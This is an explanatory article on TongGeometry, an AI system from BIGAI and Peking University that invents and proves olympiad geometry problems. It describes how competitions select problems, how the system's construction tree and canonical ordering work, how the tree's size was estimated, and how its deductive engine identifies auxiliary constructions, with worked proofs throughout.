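# TongGeometry: how an AI system proposes new olympiad geometry problems

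## Olympiad geometry problems and the system that invents them

TongGeometry is a computer program that invents olympiad-style problems in plane geometry, proves them, and solves problems written by other people. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University built it. They released a first paper in December 2024, and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in January 2026. Most AI work on mathematics competitions is about solving problems, so a program that invents them is unusual. The researchers tested it by sending ten of its problems to real competitions, and one became a question on an exam in Beijing.

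### What an olympiad geometry problem looks like

A mathematics olympiad is a contest for school students in which nearly every answer is a written proof. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest. Under its *Regulations* (2025), contestants take two exams on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books or calculators. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

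An olympiad geometry problem is short. It describes a figure in a few steps and makes a claim about it, which the contestant has to prove using school geometry such as angles, circles and similar triangles. *JMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) reproduces a typical example from that year's junior olympiad in the United States. In the triangle ABC, all angles are acute. The three altitudes, which are the perpendiculars from each corner to the opposite side, meet at a point H, called the orthocentre. The altitude from C meets AB at F, and P is the mirror image of H in the line BC. The circle through A, F and P cuts the line BC at X and Y. The contestant has to prove that CX = CY.

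In the TongGeometry papers, the steps that draw this figure are the *context* and the equality CX = CY is the *goal*. Anyone can check with a ruler that the two lengths agree in a careful drawing, but this earns no points because the drawing shows only one of the triangles that the claim covers.

### Auxiliary constructions

Some proofs need a point, line or circle that the problem statement doesn't mention, called an *auxiliary construction*. A familiar example is the line through A parallel to BC in the proof that the angles of a triangle ABC add up to 180 degrees. The angle at B equals the angle between this line and AB, and the angle at C equals the angle between the line and AC, on the other side of the triangle. These two angles and the angle at A lie side by side along the new line, so the three add up to 180 degrees.

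The junior olympiad problem can also be solved by adding a single point. Let Q be the point where the altitude FC, extended beyond C, meets the circle again, and let D be the foot of the altitude from A. The proof is as follows.

- The angles AFC and ADC are both right angles, so A, F, D and C lie on one circle. Its chords AD and FC cross at H, and the rule for crossing chords gives HA × HD = HF × HC.
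- In the circle from the problem, the chords AP and FQ also cross at H, so HA × HP = HF × HQ.
- P is the mirror image of H, so HP is twice HD. Comparing the two equations, HQ must be twice HC, which makes C the midpoint of HQ.
- D is the midpoint of HP and C is the midpoint of HQ, so PQ is parallel to BC. Also CP = CH by reflection and CH = CQ, so C is equally far from P and Q.
- The line through C at right angles to PQ therefore passes through the centre of the circle. It is at right angles to BC as well, and so it cuts the chord XY in half. It meets BC at C, hence CX = CY.

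Each step is routine once Q is drawn, but finding Q is hard because nothing in the statement points to it and a solver could add endlessly many other points, lines and circles. Programs have the same trouble, since they can draw conclusions from a fixed figure mechanically, but choosing what to add takes something like taste or experience. In *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute the continued dominance of specialised geometry systems over general language models to weak heuristics for auxiliary constructions.

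The writer of a problem has an advantage over the solver. A writer who has drawn the whole figure, including Q, and noticed that CX = CY can leave Q out of the statement. TongGeometry exploits this advantage on a very large scale.

### How competitions get their problems

An olympiad needs new problems every year and gets them by asking for proposals. For the IMO, the host country appoints a Problem Selection Committee, and every other participating country is expected to send it up to six problems with solutions. The problems should be new and must not have been used in or proposed for any other competition. The committee draws up a shortlist, from which the jury, made up of the team leaders with one vote each, chooses the six exam problems. For the 2026 contest, proposals were due on 17 April, the leaders received the shortlist on 10 July and the students sat the first paper on 15 July.

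In the 2023 round, about 160 proposals came in, the committee shortlisted about 30, and the jury picked six, according to a committee member's account, *Looking back on the Problem Selection Committee* (2023). The leaders rejected many of the shortlisted problems because someone in the room knew one that was too similar. The writer remarks that sixteen committee members cannot match the combined memory of some 200 leaders and observers.

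Smaller contests have their own versions of the procedure. The relevant one here is the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), an online proof contest open to all American middle and high school students. Its organisers aim for roughly IMO difficulty, according to USEMO's *US Ersatz Math Olympiad* page. The director is Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who also wrote the solution notes above. In *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes*, Chen (2020) describes how he turns proposals into an exam. He collects the submissions into a packet of about 20 problems, since reviewers tire when there are more than 30. Between 10 and 25 volunteers then try the problems over several weeks and rate each one for difficulty and quality. Chen uses the ratings and, above all, the written comments to draft a six-problem test, which a second group of volunteers tries out.

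"Shortlisted" therefore means different things in different contests. The IMO shortlist contains the problems that remained after a committee rejected about four in five proposals. According to Chen's correspondence with the TongGeometry team, a shortlisted USEMO problem is one that the director has sent to his review panel but the panel has not yet judged.

Only a national team leader can submit problems to the IMO, but USEMO accepts proposals from anyone who includes a full solution, according to its guidelines for authors (USEMO, 2025). A research group can therefore submit problems written by its program directly to USEMO.

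### Why proposing carries prestige

Competitions credit problem authors by country or by name. The official International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 Problems* (2025) names the proposing country under each problem. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists the countries behind that year's six problems as the United States, Vietnam, Colombia, Lithuania, Italy and Singapore, in that order. Vietnam proposed the geometry problem. USEMO credits individual authors in its solutions packet.

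Proposing problems is esteemed partly because good problems are scarce. The 2023 committee member's first lesson was that a committee cannot select good problems if nobody submits any. It must then accept poor easy problems or let the whole paper become harder. Some mathematicians have also long felt that asking questions is a higher art than answering them. Georg Cantor, who later founded set theory, defended that thesis when he took his doctorate in 1867, according to the history archive MacTutor.

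Good geometry problems are hard to write, though their statements are so short that it seems possible to find one by chance. In *Writing Olympiad Geometry*, Chen (2014) describes having long wondered whether he could produce problems by drawing lines and circles at random until three lines seemed to meet at a point or four points seemed to lie on a circle. He tried it for two hours one night and found nothing. Eighteen months later, in *Writing Olympiad Geometry Problems*, Chen (2015) explained the approach behind his first two olympiad problems to reach a contest, one of them in a selection test for the American IMO team. Two hours by hand is a small sample. A computer can keep drawing for much longer, but it needs a way to recognise when it has found something.

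### TongGeometry

*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint from a two-year collaboration between BIGAI and Peking University. It has eight authors, with Chi Zhang of BIGAI first and Song-Chun Zhu, who belongs to both institutions, last. The "Tong" in TongGeometry is Chinese for "general". The peer-reviewed article (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), with the same title and authors, appeared on 26 January 2026. China Daily (2026) also lists Peking University's schools of psychology and of intelligence science, and its AI institute in Wuhan, among the participants. A laboratory at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where five of the eight authors have affiliations, sponsored USEMO in 2024, the year the team submitted its problems there.

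As a solver, the system looks for a proof of a given problem, adding auxiliary constructions where it needs them. As a proposer, it produces a problem and its proof together. Zhang and colleagues compare earlier programs to students, who only solve problems, and their own to a coach. Yang (2026), writing in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, called it the first system in the world that can both solve and propose problems. The abstract of the journal article describes this dual capability but does not claim that the system was the first to have it.

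TongGeometry is measured against AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024. AlphaGeometry combines a deduction engine with a language model trained on millions of computer-generated theorems and proofs. Trinh, Wu and He (2024) reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that it solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with ten for the best earlier method.

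TongGeometry solved all 30 problems on a single consumer-grade machine, which was a striking result at the end of 2024. Since then, other AI systems have done well across all the subjects at the IMO. The best systems in 2025, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored 35 points out of 42. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score, according to Richard Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A high score on past geometry problems no longer sets a system apart, so TongGeometry's ability to propose problems is now more distinctive than its ability to solve them.

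TongGeometry starts from a blank page and draws a figure one *action* at a time, each a single construction step such as a midpoint or the centre of a circle. It then applies fixed rules to a *deductive database*, a store of geometric facts, until nothing new follows. To extract a problem, the program takes one of these facts as the goal and traces its proof backwards. The actions that draw the points named in the fact become the context. Any further actions that the proof relies on become the auxiliary constructions, which the problem statement omits, as the junior olympiad problem omits Q. The program repeats this in a search through possible figures, using statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems to decide where to look. In thirty days on 10,368 processor cores, it produced 6.7 billion problems that need at least one auxiliary construction, 4.1 billion of which have a symmetric figure.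 The collection was far too large to review by hand, so Zhang and colleagues wrote scoring rules to select candidates for difficulty and suitability, and asked two strong young competitors, one of them a 2023 IMO gold medallist, to go through a batch. The researchers then submitted four problems to the Beijing contest of China's National High School Mathematics League and six to USEMO. The Beijing organisers put one on their paper, and USEMO shortlisted two.

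## Writing every figure as a sequence of construction steps

TongGeometry first places a triangle, and each later action uses existing points to produce something new. All ten problems that the researchers sent to competitions start from a triangle.

One of the figures that Zhang and colleagues discuss shows how this works. From an acute triangle ABC, the following sequence draws it:

1. D, the foot of the altitude from A.
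2. E, the foot of the altitude from B.
3. F, the foot of the altitude from C.
4. H, the point where AD and BE meet.
5. O, the centre of the circle through B, C and H.
6. N, the centre of the circle through D, E and F.

The system found that N is the midpoint of AO, whatever acute triangle one starts with.

In the system's own language, an action is a short command that gives the name of the new point, the type of construction and the points it uses. Step 4 would read `H = IntersectLineLine(A, D, B, E)`. Two more commands appear in the system's proofs of Problem 4 from the 2024 IMO. That problem concerns a triangle ABC and its incircle, the circle that touches all three sides, with its centre at I. One line touches the incircle at e and runs parallel to AC, meeting BC at X. Another touches it at f and runs parallel to AB, meeting BC at Y. Each proof adds a single auxiliary point:

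- `Z = ExtendEqual(A, I)` extends the segment AI beyond I by its own length.
- `Z = IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f)` puts Z where the lines Xe and Yf cross.

Both commands produce the same point. The proof that uses `ExtendEqual` then shows that Z lies on both lines, while the proof that uses the intersection shows that I is the midpoint of AZ.

The available actions depend only on the current figure, not on how it was drawn. The number of options grows quickly as points are added. Three points have three midpoints between them and one circle through all three. Ten points have up to 45 midpoints and 120 circles, and there are 630 ways to intersect a line through two of them with a line through two others. Each option leads to a new figure with options of its own, so the figures branch out from the starting triangle like a tree.

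### One order for each figure

The figures form a tree only if a single route leads to each one, and without a further rule many routes can lead to the same figure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a triangle's incentre (the centre of its incircle) and its circumcircle (the circle through its three corners). Neither construction needs the other, so a program can draw them in either order and get the same figure. Five independent actions on the same triangle have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Most figures have fewer because some actions depend on others. Of the 720 ways to order the six actions in the list above, only 24 avoid using a point before it exists.

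TongGeometry keeps one of these orders, the canonical form, and discards the rest. Three rules are enough to single out one order for any set of actions:

1. An action comes after the actions that draw the points it uses.
2. If two actions of different types could go in either order, a fixed ranking of the types decides. In an alphabetical ranking, for instance, the circumcircle comes before the incentre.
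3. If the two actions are of the same type, the names of their points decide, so the midpoint of AB comes before the midpoint of AC.

If constructions are ranked alphabetically, so that "circumcentre" comes before "foot" and "foot" before "intersection", these rules leave only one of the 24 orders, which is D, E, F, N, H, O. Any other ranking would also work, as long as it stays the same throughout.

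A program can apply such rules while it draws, without listing all the orders first. Suppose it has just drawn the incentre. Drawing the circumcircle next would put the two in the wrong order, so the program skips that step. No figure is lost, because another branch of the tree draws the circumcircle first and then the incentre. The program can still draw a circle through the incentre, because that circle could not have been drawn earlier.

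Five independent actions now take up one path in the tree instead of 120. Longer sequences save far more, because 28 independent actions would have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible orders.

The program also prunes impossible and redundant actions. If M is the midpoint of BC, for example, no circle passes through B, M and C, because they lie on a line. Parallel lines have no intersection either. Redundant actions are harder to spot from the commands alone. The three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point, so once AD and BE have produced H, intersecting AD with CF would only produce H again. The two commands for Z in the IMO problem look quite different but also produce the same point. Establishing this takes a proof, although an accurate drawing makes it obvious.

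Some duplicates remain after both measures. For example, you can complete triangle ABC to a parallelogram by marking the midpoint M of BC and then extending AM beyond M by its own length to reach the fourth corner, D. You can also find D first, by drawing parallels to AB and AC, and then mark M where AD crosses BC. Both sequences end with the same five points, but they use different actions, so no rule about order can merge them. A program would have to compare the finished figures to detect the duplicate.

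### Estimating the number of figures

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the tree contains about 10⁵⁶ mirror-symmetric figures built in up to 28 actions. They sampled 1,024 random paths through the tree, multiplied the numbers of choices at each step along a path, and averaged the products.

A small tree shows why this works. Suppose there are only three actions, all independent: the circumcircle, the incentre and the midpoint of BC. If actions must be taken in alphabetical order, a path that starts with the circumcircle can continue with either of the other two, one that starts with the incentre can continue only with the midpoint, and one that starts with the midpoint has to stop. The task is to estimate how many figures contain exactly two of the three.

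| First action | Choices at the first step | Choices at the second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumcircle | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Incentre | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A random path is equally likely to start with any of the three actions, so the average product is (6 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 3. This matches the actual number of pairs three actions can form. Repeating this for every length and adding the results gives an estimate for the whole tree.

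Donald Knuth devised the method in 1962 to predict how long a search program would run. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, proved that the estimate is right on average for any tree. The chance that a random path reaches a particular figure is one divided by the product of the numbers of choices at each step along the way. When the path reaches that figure, the estimate goes up by the same product. Multiplying the chance by this increase gives one, so each figure adds exactly one to the average.

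This proof works only if each figure has a single route, which the canonical form ensures. If the three actions could come in any order, there would be three choices at the first step, two at the second and one at the third, so the method would estimate six complete figures instead of one. The same problem arises in software testing when a program's parts can run in different orders with the same result, and *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* (2025) reports that Knuth's method can then overcount substantially. *Estimating the Number of Nodes and Paths in a DAG* (Rote, 2026) analyses a remedy that Leonard Pitt proposed in 1987, which divides the number of choices at each step by the number of possible last steps into the new figure. The estimate in the example is then 3/1 × 2/2 × 1/3 = 1 on every path.

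The canonical form gives the right average too, but the individual results vary much more. Only one path in six reaches the figure with all three constructions, and it contributes a product of six while the others contribute nothing. With ten independent actions, only one path in 3,628,800 would reach the complete figure, and a sample of 1,024 would almost certainly miss it. TongGeometry's tree should be less extreme because new points open up new actions. Even so, a path that begins with a late-ranking action can no longer take any of the independent actions that rank before it, and a few paths with very large products can dominate the average.

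Knuth met this problem when he estimated how many routes a chess knight can take without crossing its own track. His first ten random walks gave an average of 6.7 billion positions, with a single walk contributing 88% of the sum. The next ten gave an average of 0.68 billion. After 1,000 walks the estimate was 3.12 billion, close to the true value of 3.14 billion, though Knuth said this might have been unusually good luck. None of the 1,000 walks reached the 27th move, where the tree has more than seven million positions.

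Rote had less luck when he tested Pitt's version by estimating the number of orderings of eight numbers, which is 40,320. After 1,000 random paths, his estimate was 77,136, and one path accounted for 63% of the sum. The estimate took far more paths to settle, and after ten million it was 40,821.

The variation within a sample isn't a reliable check on the estimate, because a sample that has missed the rare large values looks uniform. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, suggest dividing the largest value in the sample by the sum of all the values. If this ratio is small, for example below 0.01, no single value dominates and the estimate is probably sound, though they construct a case in which the test fails. They applied the test to another of Knuth's problems, counting the paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never visit the same point twice,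 of which there are about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The ratio was still above 0.2 with 1,000 samples and became appreciably small only at around 10,000.

A sample of 1,024 paths is therefore small for a tree with some 10⁵⁶ figures. The estimate also depends heavily on the average number of choices at each step. A tree with 100 choices at each step would have 10⁵⁶ figures at its 28th level, but with 80 choices it would have about 500 times fewer. Sampling error is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high, since most samples miss the largest products. Duplicates such as the two parallelogram sequences raise the estimate, because the method counts each sequence as a separate figure.

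The method worked better in Knuth's own tests than his warnings suggested. He tried it on dozens of problems, including some chosen as bad examples, and in nearly every case ten walks gave the right order of magnitude. But his trees were far smaller than TongGeometry's, so the exponent 56 may not be accurate to within a few units.

Even if the estimated total were ten billion times too high and each of TongGeometry's 4.1 billion symmetric problems came from a different figure, those problems would cover fewer than one figure in 10³⁶. No computer could work through the whole tree, so the quality of the problems depends on which branches the program explores.

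### What the language cannot express

The tree contains only figures and facts that the language can describe. Zhang and colleagues counted 43 geometry problems in the IMO from 2000 to 2024. They set five aside and found that the language could express 33 of the other 38 (87%). Those 33 are 77% of all 43 problems.

The printed proofs for the 2024 problem give an idea of which facts can be written in the language: equal angles, lengths or ratios, similar or congruent triangles, points that share a line or a circle, and perpendicular lines. Some statements about sums can also be written as equalities. The problem asks for a proof that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees, where K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB and P is the point where the line AI meets the circumcircle again. The system writes this as an equality between KIL and XPY, which works if angles carry a direction, so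 that swapping the two outer letters reverses the sign. None of these kinds of fact can express that one length is greater than another.

A problem's wording can also be an obstacle, because it may describe a point without explaining how to draw it. The IMO statement describes X as a point on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. A construction sequence has to draw that line before it can locate X. It finds the point E where the incircle touches AC, takes the point e directly opposite E on the circle, and draws the parallel to AC through e until it meets BC at X. Zhang and colleagues note that human authors often hide a simple construction behind such a condition, which is part of what makes a problem difficult. They regard translating ordinary language into constructions as an open problem.

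Translation can also make a problem easier. The system's proofs use E, e and the corresponding points F and f from the first line, although the official statement mentions none of them. A contestant has to think of these points, but the solver is given them in the figure. The problems TongGeometry invents need no translation because they start as constructions. The language still limits what it can propose, so it cannot pose a problem about an inequality if the language has no way to state one.

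For AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind extended AlphaGeometry's language to cover moving points, linear equations between angles, ratios or distances, and problems whose figures have no direct construction. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that these additions raised the share of IMO geometry problems the language can express from 66% to 88%. It still could not express inequalities or problems with a variable number of points.

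The 88% and TongGeometry's 87% are based on different problem counts. DeepMind's researchers counted 45 geometry problems over the same years and split some into parts, for a total of 50. Later systems of this type have had similar limits. InternGeometry, a language-model agent by Zhao and colleagues, failed on six of 51 IMO problems. Most of those six require calculations that such geometry languages cannot express.

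## Deducing facts and turning them into problems

After TongGeometry draws a figure, it has a set of named points but nothing to prove yet. Its deductive database then derives facts about the figure, starting from those the constructions guarantee, such as that a midpoint cuts its segment in half. Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described the deductive database method in 2000, and both AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry build on it.

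### Facts and rules

The database holds ten kinds of fact. Nine of them appear in the two proofs of 2024 IMO Problem 4 in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues.

| Example from the proofs | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cong (AI, IZ)` | AI and IZ have the same length |
| `eqratio (AB, AL, AZ, AI)` | AB is to AL as AZ is to AI |
| `eqangle (KIL, XPY)` | The angles KIL and XPY are equal |
| `contri (AFI, ZfI)` | The triangles AFI and ZfI are congruent |
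| `simtri (ACZ, AKI)` | The triangles ACZ and AKI are similar |
| `eqline (Yf, Zf)` | Yf and Zf are the same line, so Y, f and Z lie on one line |
| `eqcircle (None, CPY, None, PYZ)` | The circle through C, P and Y is also the circle through P, Y and Z |
| `perp (AEI)` | The angle AEI is a right angle |
| `midp (I, AZ)` | I is the midpoint of AZ |

The tenth kind is presumably that two lines are parallel, since one of the problems the team sent to the Beijing contest asks for a proof of that.

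A rule has an "if" part and a "then" part. When facts in the database match the "if" part, the program adds the "then" part as a new fact. Several rules work together in the opening of one of the two IMO proofs. Here F is the point where the incircle, with centre I, touches AB, and f is the point opposite F. Y lies on the tangent at f, and the auxiliary point Z is reached by extending AI by its own length.

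1. AI = IZ by construction, and FI = If because both are radii. The angles AIF and ZIf are equal because they lie opposite each other where two lines cross. The triangles AFI and ZfI therefore have two equal sides with an equal angle between them, which makes them congruent.
2. Congruent triangles have equal angles, so the angle AFI equals the angle ZfI.
3. The tangents at F and f make equal angles with the diameter Ff. Combined with the previous fact, this means that there is no angle between the lines Yf and Zf.
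4. Two lines through f with no angle between them are the same line, so Y, f and Z lie on one line.

TongGeometry applies its rules breadth-first. It derives everything that follows directly from the initial facts, then everything that follows once those results are added, and so on. The printed proof has 33 lines in nine layers. The six lines of the first layer rely only on facts that the proof takes as known, and each of the next six lines relies on one line from the first layer. The ninth layer contains only the goal.

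The process has to stop because the rules never add points, and a fixed set of points allows only a limited number of facts, though that number can be large. Eleven points form 55 pairs. If each pair gave a different line, there would be 2,970 ordered pairs of lines, each defining an angle, and about 4.4 million possible equalities between two angles. In practice the rules produce only some of these. AlphaGeometry's engine usually finishes a figure within seconds and takes at most a few minutes, according to Trinh and colleagues.

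A database that has stopped growing does not contain every true fact about the figure. *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* points out that the method is not a decision procedure, and that what a program can prove with it depends on the choice of rules. A missing fact may be false, or the rules may be unable to derive it. Wu's method, which translates the figure into algebraic equations, can in principle check any equality. But its calculations can take a great deal of time and memory, and Zhang and colleagues object that the steps mean little to someone looking at the diagram. Readable steps matter for a program that proposes problems, because competition reviewers want a solution they can read.

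The choice of rules depends partly on engineering. Newclid's *Rules* documents an engine developed from AlphaGeometry's and numbers its rules from 0 to 92. The first 43 come from AlphaGeometry, and the rest include complete theorems, such as the theorem that a triangle's three altitudes meet at a point. The developers abandoned some rules, usually because they slowed the program.

### Merging equal objects

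TongGeometry puts equal angles into one class instead of storing each equality separately. Any two angles in the same class are equal. If ten angles are equal, a single class replaces 45 facts, one for each pair, that would all repeat the same information.

Classes grow by merging. Suppose one class contains four equal angles and another contains six. If a rule shows that an angle in one class equals an angle in the other, the program merges the two classes, which makes 24 new equalities available to the other rules.

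The same works for lengths, ratios, lines and circles, which is why the proofs express "Y, f and Z lie on one line" as an equality between two lines. Once Yf and Zf are the same line, either can serve as the side of an angle in place of the other. The proof uses this immediately to replace f with Z in the angle AYf. AlphaGeometry also stores equal objects together, in a graph. The two systems differ more in how they calculate with angles.

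### Full angles

School geometry often splits one theorem into separate cases. For example, if two points P and Q on a circle are on the same side of a chord AB, the angles APB and AQB are equal. If they are on opposite sides, the angles add up to 180 degrees. A program that used ordinary angles would need a rule for each case and a way to tell which one applied.

TongGeometry uses full angles between lines. The full angle from one line to another is how far the first must turn anticlockwise to become parallel to the second. Clockwise turns count as negative, and angles that differ by 180 degrees count as equal because half a turn brings a line back to its original direction. Suppose that P and Q lie on a circle, on opposite sides of the chord AB, and that angle APB is 70 degrees and angle AQB is 110 degrees. The turn from QA to QB goes the opposite way from the turn from PA to PB, so the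 full angles are 70 and −110 degrees. These differ by 180 degrees and so count as equal, which lets a single rule cover points on the same side of the chord and points on opposite sides.

The goal of the 2024 IMO problem likewise becomes the angle equality KIL = XPY, because a sum of 180 degrees counts as zero.

Full angles also lose some information. Two crossing lines have two angle bisectors, at right angles to each other, and the same full-angle equation describes both. A point that satisfies this equation at two corners of a triangle may therefore be the incentre or one of the three excentres, the centres of the circles that touch one side and the extensions of the other two. Newclid's incentre theorem rule is valid for all four points.

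### Chasing angles

Much of an olympiad proof consists of "angle chasing", in which one equality after another carries an angle from one part of the figure to another. The final step of the IMO proof is an example. By then the program knows two equalities:

- The angle AIK equals the angle PYX.
- The angle AIL equals the angle PXY.

The angles on the left share the line AI, and those on the right share the line XY. Subtracting one equality from the other removes both lines and leaves KIL = XPY, which is the goal.

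The hard part for a program is finding two equalities that fit together in this way among thousands that don't. TongGeometry uses an index for this. If an index files each equality under the lines that form its angles, the two equalities above both appear under the combination of AI and XY, and the program can find them there without comparing every pair of equalities.

AlphaGeometry gives this work to a separate algebra component. Trinh and colleagues write the direction of each line as an unknown, so an equality between two angles becomes a linear equation in four unknowns. An equality between two ratios also becomes linear when they take logarithms, because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms. The component collects these equations in a table and applies Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations to isolate each unknown. It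 then checks the result for new equalities and passes them to the deductive database. The two components take turns until neither finds anything more.

Elimination finds every linear consequence of the equations, including those a lookup was not designed to find. For example, if four lengths satisfy a : b = b : c and a : d = d : c, then b² and d² both equal ac, so b = d. Elimination derives this directly. A program that can only link equal ratios gets as far as b : d = d : b and needs another rule to conclude that b = d.

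Elimination, however, makes it harder to reconstruct a proof. A new equality may depend on many equations, and AlphaGeometry has to solve an optimisation problem to find the smallest sufficient set. With a lookup, the program already has the two facts it combined. The lookup also lets a single engine do all the deduction. On its own, TongGeometry's engine solved 18 of the 30 IMO problems in AlphaGeometry's test set, against 14 for AlphaGeometry's two components together. The engines also use different rules, so these scores don't isolate the effect of using lookup instead of elimination.

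### Reading positions from the drawing

Some rules depend on the order of points on a line, which equalities do not determine. Suppose O and C are three centimetres apart, and a point A on the same line is half as far from O as from C. A could lie between them, one centimetre from O, or on the far side of O, three centimetres from O and six from C.

This affects one version of Thales's theorem. Two lines meet at O, with A and C on one and B and D on the other. Under this version, AB is parallel to CD if OA : AC = OB : BD. But if A lies between O and C while O lies between B and D, the ratios can be equal without AB and CD being parallel.

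TongGeometry settles such questions using the figure it has drawn. Every point has coordinates, so the program can check whether A lies between O and C. Other engines do the same. Newclid adds a condition to this version of Thales's theorem that A and B must occupy corresponding positions. AlphaGeometry checked in the background whether the corners of two similar triangles run in the same direction, and Newclid makes that check explicit.

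The weakness of this approach is that a drawing shows only one triangle, and the order of points can change with the triangle's shape. For example, the foot of the altitude from A lies between B and C in an acute triangle, but outside segment BC if the angle at B is obtuse. A proof that takes the order from a drawing covers only triangles with the same order. Nine of the ten problems the team submitted to competitions specify an acute triangle, which excludes many of these changes. Full angles also help, because an argument that uses them often covers several arrangements.

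### The test for an auxiliary construction

A completed database contains a very large number of facts, but most would make poor problems. Many follow directly from a construction. For example, if the figure includes a segment's midpoint, the two halves of the segment are equal. TongGeometry looks for facts whose proofs need something that the problem statement can leave out.

For each fact, it compares two lists of actions:

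- The *construction sequence* contains the fewest actions that draw every point named in the fact.
- The *proof sequence* contains the actions that draw every point used in the recorded proof.

The points named in a fact also occur in its proof, so the proof sequence always includes the whole construction sequence. If the two sequences are identical, the proof uses only points that the statement has to mention. If the construction sequence is a *proper subset* of the proof sequence, TongGeometry can turn the fact into a problem. The actions that occur only in the proof sequence are the auxiliary construction.

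AlphaGeometry uses the same principle, which Trinh and colleagues call the "dependency difference", to separate problems from auxiliary constructions. Only about 9% of the 100 million theorems it generated needed an auxiliary construction.

### A median and an incircle

In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a figure of eleven points. They label the incentre E and use I for an ordinary point of intersection. The construction starts from a triangle ABC and continues as follows.

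1. D is the midpoint of BC.
2. E is the incentre.
3. F, G and H are the feet of the perpendiculars from E to BC, CA and AB. The incircle touches the sides at these points.
4. I is the point where the lines EF and GH meet.
5. J and K are the points where the parallel to BC through I meets AB and AC.

The article states the goal as AI = DI, which is false in general as a statement about lengths. For example, if A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), then D = (2, 0), the incentre is at about (1.46, 1.05), and I is at about (1.46, 1.62). AI is then about 1.45, but DI is about 1.71.

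A, I and D do lie on one line in every triangle. In the example, the line AD falls three units for every unit it moves to the right. The line from A to I has the same slope, since it falls 1.38 while moving 0.46 to the right. Nalabolu and Wang (2020), in *Concurrence of the Median, a Chord and a Diameter of the Incircle*, present this theorem as an interactive diagram in which the reader can drag the corners of the triangle. In their version, the lines AD, GH and EF pass through one point.

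The mistake may come from the notation. The system writes "A, I and D lie on one line" as an equality between the lines AI and DI. Without a label marking AI and DI as lines, "AI = DI" looks like an equality between lengths.

The proof uses J and K to show that I is the midpoint of JK:

- The line EF is at right angles to BC, and JK is parallel to BC. The angle EIJ is therefore a right angle, and so is EIK.
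- The angle EHJ is also a right angle, because H is the foot of the perpendicular from E to AB and J lies on AB. The points E, I, H and J therefore lie on a circle with diameter EJ. In the same way, E, I, G and K lie on a circle with diameter EK.
- In the circle with diameter EJ, the angles EJI and EHI are equal because they stand on the same chord, EI. In the circle with diameter EK, the angles EKI and EGI are equal for the same reason.
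- EH and EG are both radii of the incircle, so the triangle EHG has equal angles at H and G. These are the angles EHI and EGI, since I lies on HG. Hence the angles EJI and EKI are equal as well.
- The triangle EJK therefore has equal angles at J and K, which makes EJ and EK equal. The line EI meets JK at a right angle, so it cuts JK in half and I is the midpoint of JK.
- JK is parallel to BC, so the triangle AJK is a smaller copy of ABC with the same corner A. The line from A through the midpoint of JK must also pass through the midpoint of BC, which is D.

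If AB = AC, J and K coincide with H and G, and the result follows from the symmetry of the figure.

Another proof uses Simson's theorem. If a point lies on the circle through the three corners of a triangle, the feet of the perpendiculars from that point to the three sides lie on one line. Mui solves a closely related problem this way in *EF bisects XY*. Here, the proof uses points J on AB and K on AC, chosen so that JK is parallel to BC and the circle through A, J and K passes through E. Since AE bisects the angle at A, E is equally far from J and K, so the perpendicular from E to JK ends at the midpoint of JK. By Simson's theorem, this midpoint lies on GH. It also lies on EF, so it is I. The rest is the same as before.

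The first proof also shows when the equality of lengths is true. The right-angled triangles EHJ and EGK are congruent, so HJ = GK. Unless AB = AC, one of J and K is closer to A than the touching point on its side, and the other is further away by the same amount. AJ + AK is therefore equal to AH + AG, which is AB + AC − BC. Dividing by AB + AC gives the scale of the smaller triangle AJK, and this is also the fraction of AD that lies between A and I:

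AI / AD = 1 − BC / (AB + AC)

The fraction is one half only if AB + AC is twice BC. An equilateral triangle meets this condition, so AI and DI would look equal in a drawing of a nearly equilateral triangle. In the example the fraction is about 0.46.

The subset test gives different results for different facts about the figure. In the table, each letter stands for the action that draws the point with that label.

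| Fact | Construction sequence | Proof sequence | Auxiliary construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EG = EH | E, G, H | E, G, H | None |
| I is the midpoint of JK | E, F, G, H, I, J, K | E, F, G, H, I, J, K | None |
| A, I and D lie on one line | D, E, F, G, H, I | D, E, F, G, H, I, J, K | J, K |

The fact that I is the midpoint of JK is the core of the proof, but it has no auxiliary construction because its statement already includes J and K. The statement of the last fact includes neither. As a competition problem, it would read roughly as follows: "The incircle of triangle ABC has centre E and touches BC, CA and AB at F, G and H. The lines EF and GH meet at I. Prove that the line AI passes through the midpoint of BC." A contestant has to think of drawing the parallel through I.

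A different construction sequence would turn the same theorem into a different problem. If the program had drawn I as the intersection of AD and EF, the problem would have been to prove that I lies on GH. The canonical form doesn't merge the two versions.

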